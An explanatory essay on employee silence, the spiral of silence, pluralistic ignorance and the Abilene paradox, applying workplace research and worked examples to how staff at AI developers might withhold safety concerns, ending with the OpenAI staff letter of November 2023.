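# Employee silence and the spiral of silence inside AI developers

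## Employee silence, the spiral of silence and the question for AI companies

Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people at work who could act on it. Management researchers began studying it as a separate subject around 2000. The spiral of silence is an older idea from public opinion research about how silence spreads. People who believe they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it stop speaking. If such a spiral ran inside a company, many of its staff could share a worry while each believed hardly anyone else did.

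AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff see how a model behaves, and how the company responds, before most people outside do. A safety concern is a staff member's belief that one of the company's models, decisions or practices risks serious harm. An engineer might think that managers are cutting tests short to meet a launch date, or that a new model would help an untrained person make a weapon. Others might have the broader worry that their employer is racing its rivals toward systems that nobody knows how to control. A missing test is fairly easy to check, but informed colleagues disagree about whether the company should build such systems at all, so someone with that broader worry has more reason to see who else shares it.

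### Voice and silence at work

Voice means telling someone at work about a problem or an idea that they could act on. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses "upward voice" for employees volunteering such input to someone in a higher position, and silence for withholding it. *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) describes two literatures with little exchange between them. Industrial relations scholars study unions and grievance procedures and treat leaving as the alternative to voice, while organizational behavior scholars study how individual employees decide whether to speak up and treat silence as the alternative. A worried researcher at an AI developer can do any of these things, so both literatures are relevant. Wilkinson and colleagues note that research on individual employees has dealt mainly with suggestions for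 improvement and less with warnings about harmful practices, a gap that matters here because a safety concern is usually a warning.

*Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021) adopts Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos's definition of silence as withholding one's genuine view from people one believes can change the situation. Under this definition, employees are silent if they vote yes in a meeting while privately disagreeing, have a question but don't ask it, or complain to friends at lunch but never to a manager. Employees who say nothing because they know of no problem are not counted as silent.

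Organizational silence is employee silence so common in an organization that it is the normal response to problems. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who coined the term in a 2000 paper, wanted to explain why whole workforces keep quiet, rather than why particular people do. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of that paper, retells the story of the emperor's new clothes with a chief executive as the emperor. The employees can all see that he is naked and whisper about it in private, but only the naive mention it in public. The rest keep quiet because they share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it would make no difference. Morrison and Milliken trace these beliefs to managers who fear criticism from employees, discount it, and regard agreement as a sign of health. Such managers may take the silence for consensus.

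Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group wrongly believe that most others disagree with them. In the standard example, students who are uneasy about heavy drinking watch their peers drink without complaint and conclude that the others are comfortable with it. A group in this state may do what none of its members wanted, an outcome that Jerry Harvey named the Abilene paradox. The naked executive's staff have organizational silence without pluralistic ignorance. They have told one another what they think, so they would learn nothing new from a memo about their colleagues' views. An AI developer therefore has to ask both whether staff keep concerns from managers and what they believe about one another.

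### Noelle-Neumann's spiral

The theory of how such beliefs might go wrong comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). Noelle-Neumann, who directed a polling institute at Allensbach in West Germany, wanted to know how one opinion comes to dominate a country.

Noelle-Neumann began with the fear of isolation. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, many people gave a plainly wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. She concluded that avoiding isolation matters more to most people than their own judgment. She used "fear of isolation" to mean both the fear of being cut off by others and doubt about one's own ability to judge the matter.

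People who fear isolation need to know when they risk it, so they watch those around them. She called this capacity a "quasi-statistical organ". People use it to estimate how many others hold each view, how strongly they hold it and how likely it is to win. They watch more closely when they expect to have to take a stand in public.

People who think their view is dominant or gaining ground speak freely, while those who think theirs is losing ground grow less sure of themselves and say less. Everyone then hears the first view more often and more confidently expressed, and hears the second less, so each person who tries to gauge opinion sees a more lopsided picture than the last one did. Noelle-Neumann took an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought religion had lost its hold on eighteenth-century France in this way. Believers heard the Church fall silent, each feared being the last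 believer, and they joined a majority that was partly made up of people like themselves.

To measure willingness to speak, her interviewers asked West Germans whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey began discussing a controversial topic. In August 1972 she compared people who all expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Of the 229 who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have liked to discuss it, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger, so the larger group was less willing to speak. Interest in politics did not explain the difference, which appeared both among people who were interested (67% against 43%) and among those who were not (34% against 16%).

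In Noelle-Neumann's account, expectations about the future mattered more than present numbers. A 1971 survey on whether West Germany should recognize East Germany found the two camps about equal in size. But 70% of supporters expected more people to join their side within a year, compared with only 29% of opponents. She held that someone who expects to win will speak up even when in the minority. If she was right, an employee who thinks the company is slowly becoming more cautious would voice a concern more readily than one who thinks the cautious side is losing, even when both see the same number of allies today.

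Two of her twelve topics did not fit the pattern. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were minorities of 17 to 25%, yet they were at least as willing to speak as the majority. She used the term "hard core" for people who speak regardless of what they think others believe. She suggested that a long struggle may wear a minority down until only its hard core is left. Such people also help start new opinions, since someone has to speak first and only people who do not fear isolation will do it.

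In 1974, Noelle-Neumann expected people to overestimate support for whichever side talks more, but she acknowledged that confirming this would take further studies comparing real opinion with assumed opinion. Any application to a company depends on this unconfirmed step. Her results on train passengers show that people who feel outnumbered talk less, but they don't show that listeners then misjudge how common each opinion is.

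### A company in place of a nation

Noelle-Neumann's respondents were judging opinion across a whole country, which most of them knew through newspapers and television. Staff judge opinion in their company mainly by the people near them. *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) argues that spiral of silence theory has neglected these direct contacts, and that people often treat a few opinions heard nearby as a sign of what a larger group thinks. This shortcut is easy to take inside a company, but it can mislead. A researcher on a safety team might hear concern every day and overestimate how widespread it is, while someone on a product team might never hear it and underestimate it.

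The audience differs as well, because an employee who says something unpopular will see the same colleagues tomorrow, while a train traveler can get off at the next station. Eilders and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 66 studies by Jörg Matthes and co-authors, which found that believing they were in the minority silenced people more in front of those close to them than in front of strangers. Colleagues fall somewhere between the two, so the pressure at work is probably stronger than the train question suggests, but weaker than among family.

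Managers can also punish staff in ways that fellow passengers cannot, because they decide on pay, assignments and dismissal. Staff can misjudge this danger just as they can misjudge one another. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Word spreads, and colleagues conclude that the company punishes critics, whether or not the two events were connected. Morrison and Milliken expect such shared beliefs to form most easily where staff resemble each other, depend on each other's work and stay for a long time. Research teams at AI developers probably meet the first two conditions. The third is more doubtful because AI developers compete hard for staff.

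Employees can also leave, whereas citizens rarely leave their country over a disagreement. Resigning ends a person's own discomfort, but if those who leave are the ones who used to speak up, the people who remain hear less concern than before.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how far the process could go. Suppose that 100 people work at an AI developer and that 60 of them hold the same safety concern. Nobody knows that number. Instead everyone has an estimate, p, of the share of colleagues who are concerned; for a concerned person this is their perceived support, the share of colleagues whom they believe to agree with them. Each month, each concerned person speaks with a probability equal to p. The other 40 have nothing to raise. Everyone then counts the voices and takes each quiet colleague for an unconcerned one. On average 60 × p people out of 100 speak, so next month's estimate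 is

p(next) = 0.6 × p

If staff start out thinking that half their colleagues are concerned, 30 people speak in the first month and the estimate falls to 30%. Then 18 speak, then about 11, and the number keeps shrinking toward zero, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk. The same happens if staff start with the correct estimate of 60%, which falls to 36%, then 22%, then 13%.

Now suppose that 10 of the 60 are a hard core who speak every month regardless. The remaining 50 speak with probability p as before, which gives

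p(next) = 0.1 + 0.5 × p

| Month | Perceived support, no hard core | Perceived support, hard core of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 11% | 24% |
| Long run | 0% | 20% |

The decline stops at 20%, where p equals 0.1 + 0.5 × p. Each month 20 people speak, half of them from the hard core, and another 40 share their concern but say nothing. The group is in a stable state of pluralistic ignorance, estimating that 20% of staff are concerned when 60% are. The estimate stays at 20% only while the hard core remains. If the hard core resigned, 50 of the remaining 90 staff would be concerned, but the estimate would fall to 11% and then to 6%.

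A spiral can silence a minority view as well as a majority one. If only 30 of the 100 had been concerned, they would have gone quiet even faster. They would have been right to think they were a minority, but they would have underestimated its size. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which people are mistaken about what others think, and the spiral is one process that can produce it.

The result depends on how people interpret silence. Suppose instead that the 40 unconcerned staff also spoke, with probability 1 − p, and that everyone judged only by those who had spoken. From a start of 50%, 30 people would voice concern in the first month and 20 would say they had none, so the estimate would rise to 60%. A month later it would be 69%, already above the true figure, and it would keep rising. But the harsher assumption is more realistic for an office, because people with no safety concern seldom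 say so, and their silence looks the same as that of colleagues who are keeping a concern to themselves.

Still, staff who thought about it could work out how many of their colleagues were concerned. Anyone who knows that concerned people speak only half the time can divide the first month's 30 voices by 0.5 and get 60. Dividing the following month's 18 voices by 0.3 gives 60 again. If staff did this, perceived support would return to 60%, and 36 people would then speak each month, from which the same method would again give 60. The calculation is harder when there is a hard core. At the resting point, staff would have to set aside the 10 constant voices, divide the other 10 by 0.2 to get 50, and add the 10 back. Someone who divided all 20 voices by 0.2 would conclude that every employee was concerned. Chance also makes the estimate less reliable. When only 18% of concerned people speak,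 three voices more or fewer in a month change it by about 17 people.

The spiral therefore requires staff who are timid and who also take their colleagues' silence at face value, even though they know from their own case that silence can hide a concern. Experiments and surveys can test whether people do this. The example also assumes that everyone hears everyone else and that willingness to speak rises in step with perceived support. No real company fits these assumptions exactly.

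### Five explanations and a published poll

Misjudging colleagues is only one reason why an AI developer might hear few safety concerns from its staff.

Fear of punishment is the obvious alternative to the spiral of silence as an explanation for why employees keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, note that silence may make sense for an employee who expects a manager to react badly and make their work harder. Knoll reports that the people they interviewed feared damaged relationships and a bad label as well as retaliation. An employee who fears punishment may keep quiet even when they know that colleagues agree with them.

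Employees can also stay quiet for financial reasons, even where nobody would punish them for speaking. Those who own a stake in the company lose money if a public alarm lowers its value, and may prefer to wait until they have sold. Others may lack information. If the company limits each employee's access to what their own task requires, the people who would worry may never see what would worry them. Finally, staff may have looked at the evidence and sincerely agree with the company. Neither the uninformed nor the persuaded count as silent under Knoll's definition, because they are not holding anything back, but outsiders cannot tell any of the five cases apart.

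Suppose a body that staff trust runs an anonymous poll, asking everyone at the company whether they have a particular safety concern and what share of their colleagues they think have it. Everyone answers honestly. The company then shows the results to all staff and changes nothing else. The five explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen next.

| Explanation of the quiet | What the poll would find | What staff would do after seeing it |
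|---|---|---|
| Misjudging colleagues | Wide concern, and guesses well below it | Speak up more |
| Fear of punishment | Wide concern; guesses may be accurate | Mostly stay quiet under their own names |
| Money | Wide concern; guesses may be accurate | Mostly stay quiet until speaking costs them less |
| Missing information | Little concern, or many who cannot tell | Carry on as before, unless they learn the missing facts |
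| Sincere agreement | Little concern, and guesses close to it | Carry on as before, even with all the facts |

The second question in the poll helps show whether staff stay silent because they misjudge how concerned their colleagues are. If they guess the level of concern correctly and still say nothing, misjudgment cannot be the cause. If their guesses are far too low, it may be, and what they do next will test that explanation.

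That test is less conclusive than the table makes it look. Punishing one critic is easier than punishing sixty, so a published majority could embolden staff who had kept quiet because they feared their managers. It could also encourage those who had thought speaking was useless, since a majority is harder to ignore. A rise in speech after the poll would therefore fit the spiral without proving it. If speech didn't rise, that would be clearer evidence against the spiral, provided that staff had guessed their colleagues' views wrongly and believed the result.

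The effect of publishing a poll may also be temporary. In the worked example without a hard core, publishing the true figure of 60% would lead 36 people to speak the next month. If everyone went back to reading silence as lack of concern, the estimate would drop to 36%, then 22%, and the poll's effect would be nearly gone within a few months. An observer who arrived then would conclude that the information had made no difference. To keep the spiral from starting again, the company would have to repeat the poll, or staff would have to learn not to take silence as lack of concern.

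Money poses a harder problem because it may shape what people believe as well as what they say. An employee whose savings depend on the company has a reason to find its safety case convincing, and may come to do so in good faith. That person would report no concern in an honest poll, and the result would look like sincere agreement. Departures can have a similar effect. If the people who worry most resign or never apply, those who remain may sincerely agree with the company, and a poll of current staff would miss everyone who had left.

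## What surveys and experiments in other workplaces show

Most tests of the spiral of silence concern political opinion and resemble Noelle-Neumann's train question. Researchers ask people what their own view is, how many others they think share it, and then whether they would express it in a given situation.

### How much perceived support matters

Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan's 1997 meta-analysis of 17 such studies found a correlation of about 0.05 between perceived support and willingness to speak, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019) describes this effect, and the one in a 2007 follow-up, as small but statistically significant. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) found a correlation of 0.10 across 66 studies with more than 27,000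 participants.

That is still a modest effect. Suppose half of a group feel outnumbered, half feel they are in the majority, and half of the whole group speak. With a correlation of 0.10, 55% of those who felt they were in the majority would speak, compared with 45% of those who felt outnumbered. Noelle-Neumann's 1972 figures on socialism correspond to a correlation of about 0.25, much stronger than the average later result.

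An effect of 0.10 would not silence the 100-person company in the worked example, which assumed a much stronger link. With the weaker link, the 60 concerned staff might speak 55% of the time when they think they are in the majority and 45% when they feel outnumbered. Even if all of them felt outnumbered, 27 would speak each month, compared with 30 if perceived support made no difference. Anyone who took silence to mean a lack of concern would still think that only 27% of staff were concerned. But nearly all of that error would come from ordinary reticence and colleagues misreading it, rather than from the spiral.

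The effect was no weaker online than face to face, and it did not vary with the number of listeners or the kind of people in the sample. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski found the largest correlation, 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbors about obtrusive issues, which people experience directly rather than through the news. At that strength, 67% of people who felt they were in the majority would speak, compared with 33% of those who felt outnumbered. The example company would hear 20 voices a month instead of 27. Problems with an employee's own project are obtrusive, and teammates are a fairly close audience. *Context Matters*, a student thesis at the University of Groningen, adds weak evidence that work brings its own pressures, since its participants had stronger motives to censor themselves in professional settings than in personal ones.

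The averages may understate the effect. Thurre and colleagues point out that many studies record what people say they would do in an imagined situation, not whether they actually speak. A survey can also come too early, before either side has begun to lose ground, or too late, after the losing side has gone quiet. They cite a review by Bodor, who concluded that 28 of 32 studies had ignored timing or chosen the wrong moment. A single staff survey at an AI developer could be mistimed in the same way.

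Few researchers have followed people over time, although a spiral is by definition a process. *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence* (Matthes, 2015) used three rounds of a survey about unemployment. Matthes fitted a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person, and compared changes in the opinion climate with changes in people's willingness to speak. The two were related as Noelle-Neumann had predicted. This is better evidence for a spiral than a single survey, though an outside event might have changed both.

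### Whether people misjudge each other

People who feel outnumbered may be right. To find out whether they are mistaken, psychologists ask each person for their own attitude and their guess at the group's average, as in the imagined poll. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance if the average guess differs significantly from the average attitude.

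People often misjudge what others in their group think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early survey of students by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. The majority who favored admission believed they were a minority. Simply Psychology reports a more recent example, in which Sparkman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of Americans about major climate policies. Between two-thirds and four-fifths supported them, but on average people guessed that well under half did.

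Noelle-Neumann had left this step for later studies to confirm. Miller explains that it can occur together with the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others think as we do, although the two may seem to conflict. In the example company, concerned staff might guess that 40% of their colleagues share their concern, while unconcerned staff guess 20%. Each group's guess leans toward its own view, but both are well below the true figure of 60%.

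The direction of the error depends partly on which members of a group are most visible. In prisons, the guards and inmates with the most hardline views tended to make themselves spokespeople, and both groups came to think their peers were more hardline than they were. Korte (1972) found that students at Vassar, a liberal college, overestimated how liberal their peers were, the opposite of the usual conservative error. He attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and faculty. Staff at an AI developer could similarly overestimate how worried their colleagues are if the most worried were also the most vocal.

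Misjudging what others think can also change a person's own views. Prentice and Miller (1993) studied Princeton students who thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. Over the following months, the men's attitudes moved toward the supposed norm, though the women's did not. If this happened at an AI developer, some staff who at first hid a concern would later stop having it.

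Most of this evidence comes from surveys taken at a single point in time. According to Simply Psychology, Sargent and Newman (2021) caution that although such surveys show a gap between what people believe and what others think they believe, part of it may come from poor guessing or from respondents presenting themselves favorably. For instance, people can say they support a climate policy in a questionnaire without giving anything up, so true support may be lower than reported.

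### Offices and boardrooms

There is much less evidence from inside organizations. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for their 2003 study of silence, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The researchers asked why employees had kept quiet but did not test whether they had judged their colleagues' opinions correctly, so the study shows that silence was common in this small group but not that a spiral caused it.

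In *Spirals of Silence* (2003), Bowen and Blackmon applied Noelle-Neumann's theory to the workplace. They argued that employees decide whether to speak partly by judging whether their colleagues will support them. Their main example was gay and lesbian employees who keep their sexuality private at work. Bowen and Blackmon suggested that these employees may become guarded in general and say less about other subjects too. By the same reasoning, a researcher who hides doubts about whether an AI developer should exist might also become slower to mention a missing test. Bowen and Blackmon did not test their theory on new data, however.

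Testing the spiral of silence in a workplace requires measuring how much support employees think they have and then recording whether they speak. Few researchers have done this. Organizational researchers have more often asked whether a work group believes speaking up is safe and worthwhile, and members of groups that believe this tend to speak up more. That belief is different from perceived support, since an employee may feel safe speaking up and still think that nobody agrees.

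Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, came closest to a direct test. They surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies in the United States. Outside directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and their job includes judging its strategy independently. Westphal and Bednar proposed that when a company performs badly, each director underestimates how far the others share their doubts about the strategy, so directors say less in meetings and the board is slower to change course. The survey results supported this account.

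The study is relevant because it examines the mistaken belief as well as the silence. It also shows that experience and a formal duty to give independent advice do not prevent the mistake. But it was a survey, so the order of events is less certain than the theory suggests. A director might first decide to avoid a quarrel and then, for comfort, assume that the other directors were satisfied.

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the process with a small charity in Denver. For months, its vice president, Mary Seawell, attended board meetings about setting up an illegal needle exchange. She was uneasy about breaking the law but thought that nobody else was. When she finally voiced her concern, several others quickly agreed. The conflict that followed with the plan's main advocate was the start of the group's breakup. Seawell had misjudged her colleagues' views, but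 she was right that speaking up might have serious consequences.

Westphal and Bednar found that directors misjudged each other most when they had few friends on the board and came from different backgrounds. This surprised Benoît Monin, a psychologist who studies pluralistic ignorance, because people usually blame too much cohesion when directors stay silent. The finding also seems to conflict with the large silencing effect among family and friends. A possible explanation is that friends' disapproval hurts more, but friends are also more likely to tell each other privately what they think. Members of a close team might then judge each other's views accurately and still find it hard to disagree openly.

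*Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* extends the argument to security analysts, who assess companies for investors. It proposes that analysts underestimate how far other analysts share their reservations about companies' plans to buy back their own stock. If so, a whole profession could make the same mistake, even across competing firms.

Directors also have reasons for silence that do not depend on misjudging anyone. Nadya Malenko's paper on corporate boards cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. One of their main reasons was not wanting to look incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers.

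### Silence when colleagues already know

Research on managers supports fear of punishment, the most obvious alternative to the spiral as an explanation for silence. A review from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, cites research linking hostile behavior by supervisors to employees speaking up less afterwards. According to the review, trust and psychological safety encourage employees to speak up by making it seem less risky.

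Others stay quiet because speaking up has achieved nothing. Jones and Kelly (2014), in *Deafening silence?*, argue that research on healthcare has paid too much attention to silent staff and too little to organizations that do not listen. Several public inquiries in the United Kingdom found that employees had tried to report poor care, often over a long period, and that their organizations had ignored them. Jones and Kelly expect staff to fall silent eventually in organizations that disregard their concerns. An outsider who arrived at that stage might suspect a spiral of silence, even though staff had spoken up before giving up. Old emails and meeting notes could help show which had happened.

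Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, studied silence about problems that several employees already knew of. They proposed that people feel less need to report something when others could report it just as well. They expected this especially where colleagues had good relationships with managers, because an employee could assume that someone else would pass the information on.

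The team tested the idea in three studies, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and found that employees were less willing to speak about a problem when they thought others knew of it too. The other two were experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults. The results held in all three studies after the researchers statistically controlled for whether people thought it was safe to speak and whether they thought it would make a difference, so fear and futility are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

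A manager can be more likely to learn of a problem when many people know of it, even if each of them is less likely to report it. Suppose someone who alone knows of a problem has a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten people know of it and each has a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them reports it, assuming they decide independently. But a manager who does hear of the problem will probably hear from only one or two people, and may think that hardly anyone else has noticed.

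The bystander effect also makes it harder to interpret a published staff poll that might test for a spiral of silence. If the poll showed that 60% of staff shared a concern, those who had underestimated their support should be more willing to speak up, but an employee might also think that someone else who agrees could raise it instead. The two effects could cancel out, so a poll that didn't lead more staff to speak up would be weaker evidence against the spiral than it first appears.

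Both can affect the same people at once, because knowing a fact is different from judging it. Everyone on a team may know that managers skipped a safety test, while each wrongly believes that the others think skipping it was harmless. Each would then have two reasons to say nothing: the others already know, and they seem unconcerned.

### When the danger itself is unclear

People may also look to others to decide whether there is anything to worry about. Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in questionnaires, either alone or in groups of three, while what looked like smoke poured through a vent in the wall. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, half of them within two minutes. Someone reported it within six minutes in only 38% of the three-person groups, although by then the room was too smoky for them to read the questionnaires. If people in groups had acted independently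 and been as likely to report it as those who were alone, 98% of the groups would have reported it.

Simply Psychology says that participants hesitated to look anxious and watched the others for signs of alarm. Everyone was trying to seem calm, so each person took the group's calm as a sign that the situation was safe. In a later experiment by Latané and Rodin (1969), participants heard what sounded like someone falling and crying out in the next room. They were least likely to react when they were with someone the researchers had told to do nothing.

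The people in Noelle-Neumann's theory know what they think and hide it, but some of the students in the smoky room may never have concluded that there was a danger. Someone at an AI developer who sees a strange result in a safety test and notices that two senior colleagues are relaxed about it might likewise not conclude that anything is wrong. The colleagues may have a good explanation, or they may be waiting to see how everyone else responds. An employee who never formed a concern would not count as silent under Knoll's definition, and would truthfully tell a pollster that they had no concern.

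The bystander effect that Hussain and colleagues studied starts later, once people have recognized a problem and are deciding who should report it. A concern could therefore go unreported because nobody had properly formed it, or because everyone left the report to someone else.

Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, say that employees are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats at work, which are complex, unpredictable and without precedent, because the problem overloads them and they rely on leaders to decide what to do. This differs from the smoky room experiment, where people took their cue from others of equal standing. A poll of colleagues would not help much if employees believed that only their leaders understood the danger.

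### What carries over to AI developers

The link between perceived support and speaking out varied little between samples and settings, so it probably applies to staff at AI developers too. On average, it is too weak to silence a workforce by itself, but it could matter more within a close team or where other pressures already make speaking hard.

Westphal and Bednar's directors resemble a small group of senior staff deciding whether to release a model. Both groups are judging an uncertain strategy and want to look competent to people they respect. But the directors had poor financial results as a reason for doubt. Someone at a fast-growing AI developer may be worried precisely because the company is succeeding, and the usual measures of performance will then look fine.

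An entire AI developer is harder to compare with a boardroom. Miller distinguishes small groups, whose members watch each other closely and misread what they see, from large ones, whose members see only some of the others and generalize from them. A company with thousands of staff can have both problems. Members of a team may misread each other's silence in meetings and judge the rest of the company by whoever posts most often on internal message boards.

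The research on bystanders and ambiguous threats fits some safety concerns better than others. A skipped test that ten engineers know about is close to the open secrets that Hussain and colleagues studied. The fear that a future model will escape human control is closer to an ambiguous threat, because such an escape has no precedent and staff cannot easily check who is right. Smoke in a room becomes harder to ignore within minutes, but staff may live with this fear for years, which gives them time to talk to each other, read what outside researchers think, and get used to it.

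The experiments also leave out most of what an employee could lose. A student who reported the smoke risked only brief embarrassment, while an AI researcher who speaks up may risk a career and a large amount of equity. Fear and money could therefore explain much more of the silence there than these studies suggest.

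## The Abilene paradox and decisions to scale or release AI models

People who hide their doubts from each other may make decisions based on the false impression this creates. The Abilene paradox is the extreme case, in which a group chooses something that none of its members wanted. At an AI developer, this would mean that everyone who approved a larger training run or a model release had privately wanted to wait.

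### A trip that nobody wanted

*The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes a hot Sunday afternoon in Coleman, Texas, when Harvey was playing dominoes with his wife and her parents. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea, and Harvey and his mother-in-law went along with it. They drove through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning, ate a bad meal, and came home exhausted four hours after leaving. They then discovered that none of them had wanted to go. His father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

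Harvey, a management professor, believed that organizations often behave like this. In his account, members privately agree about the problem they face and what to do about it, but they don't tell each other, or they say the opposite of what they think. They then make a decision that goes against what they all want, and when it turns out badly they blame their bosses and each other. If they never discover that they had agreed, the same thing happens again.

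One of Harvey's examples is a small industrial company called Ozyx, which was spending much of its research budget on a single project. A consultant spoke separately to the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager. Each said the project would fail, and none had told the others. The vice-president thought the president was so committed to it that questioning it would probably get him fired. The research manager made his progress reports sound more positive because he thought his bosses wanted good news. At the next budget meeting they all praised the project and voted unanimously to continue it for another year. An AI developer could fund a large training run in the same way, with each manager believing the others' optimistic reports.

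In a commentary printed with a later reprint of Harvey's article, Rosabeth Moss Kanter divides the paradox into pluralistic ignorance and unwillingness to say what one thinks. Fear of punishment and misjudging colleagues are usually competing explanations for silence, but at Ozyx the vice-president was afraid of the president because he had misjudged him. Learning what the president really thought would have removed much of that fear.

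### Groupthink and false consensus

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a different failure, in which members of a close group want harmony so much that they talk themselves out of their doubts and come to believe in the decision. Harvey's family, by contrast, never believed in the trip. Harvey thought many of Janis's examples of pressure to conform were really cases of people failing to notice that they agreed.

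In the Abilene story, people underestimated how many others agreed with them, whereas the false consensus effect leads people to overestimate it. A manager who is eager to release a model may mistake silence for agreement, while each doubter feels alone. But if that manager sincerely wants the release and has the authority to order it, the decision is not an Abilene paradox, in which nobody wants the outcome. Many releases at AI developers probably don't qualify for this reason, since a few executives can decide to release a model despite widespread doubts among staff.

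### How well researchers have tested the paradox

In an epilogue to the reprint, Harvey admitted that he "cannot prove scientifically" that the paradox occurs. His in-laws might have wanted to go to Abilene and changed their story after a miserable dinner. The same problem affects his account of Watergate, the scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Jeb Magruder testified that nobody had been particularly enthusiastic about the plan, which included bugging the offices. But he testified after the scandal had become a national disgrace, and he also said those involved had thought the information could be useful.

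Vincent Bagire studied a possible case of the Abilene paradox at Makerere University Business School in Uganda, where an academic staff association voted to support a lawsuit against the education ministry, with members sharing the legal costs. He interviewed 68 employees and found that most had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought others strongly supported it. This is better evidence than a family anecdote because Bagire asked employees about both their own views and what they thought others believed. Still, people asked to pay for a lawsuit might later have played down their support for it.

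Experiments can record preferences before anyone knows the result. In an online experiment with more than 600 participants, Flores, Mannahan and Sohn (2023) found that people who cared more about how their choices affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they did not speak first. In Westphal and Bednar's survey, company directors underestimated how far other directors shared their doubts about strategy. This supports part of Harvey's account, but directors can share doubts about a strategy without unanimously opposing it.

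The evidence for groupthink is not much stronger than the evidence for the Abilene paradox. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called it "at best, mixed", and Aldag and Fuller argued that Janis based a widely applied theory on a small and restricted set of cases. Neither pattern is well enough established to assume it explains a bad decision at an AI developer.

### What records would show it

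Suppose a committee of seven, including the chief executive, decides whether to release a model. The day before the meeting, each member secretly writes down what they want and how many of the other six they think would prefer to delay. The next day they vote openly. The table gives an example of each pattern.

| Pattern | Secret preferences | Guesses by those who want delay | Open vote |
|---|---|---|---|
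| Abilene paradox | 7 for delay | Only 1 other agrees | 7 for release |
| Groupthink | 7 for release | Nobody still wants delay | 7 for release |
| False consensus | 4 for release, 3 for delay | 4 others agree, when only 2 do | 4 for release, 3 for delay |
| Fear of the chief executive | 6 for delay, 1 for release | 5 others agree, which is correct | 7 for release |

The minutes would show the same unanimous vote whether the cause was the Abilene paradox, groupthink or fear. Members' secret preferences would reveal groupthink, though an even earlier ballot might be needed to show that they once had doubts. Their guesses about what others wanted would distinguish the Abilene paradox from fear of a chief executive whose wishes everyone had judged correctly.

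AI developers are unlikely to hold such ballots, but messages to friends or notes from one-on-one meetings could partly replace them. These records might show what people wanted and what they thought their colleagues wanted. They would have to date from before the release, because afterward people have reason to remember opposing a model that caused trouble and to forget opposing one that succeeded.

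### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday morning, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. By that afternoon, more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* puts the share at about 95%. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reports that the signers said they would join Microsoft, which had hired Altman. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman.

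An Abilene paradox could explain the near-unanimity after a weekend of turmoil, but only if most of the signers, more than 350 people, privately opposed Altman's return while believing that their colleagues wanted it.

There is evidence that some people signed reluctantly. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressured. Helen Toner, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, later said many staff were scared of going against him because they had seen him retaliate against others. Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired* reports that she also said staff had seen only two options, restoring Altman or watching the company collapse. Toner had an interest in explaining why so few employees took the board's side. Even if her account is accurate, an employee who feared Altman's return might have been right that their colleagues supported him.

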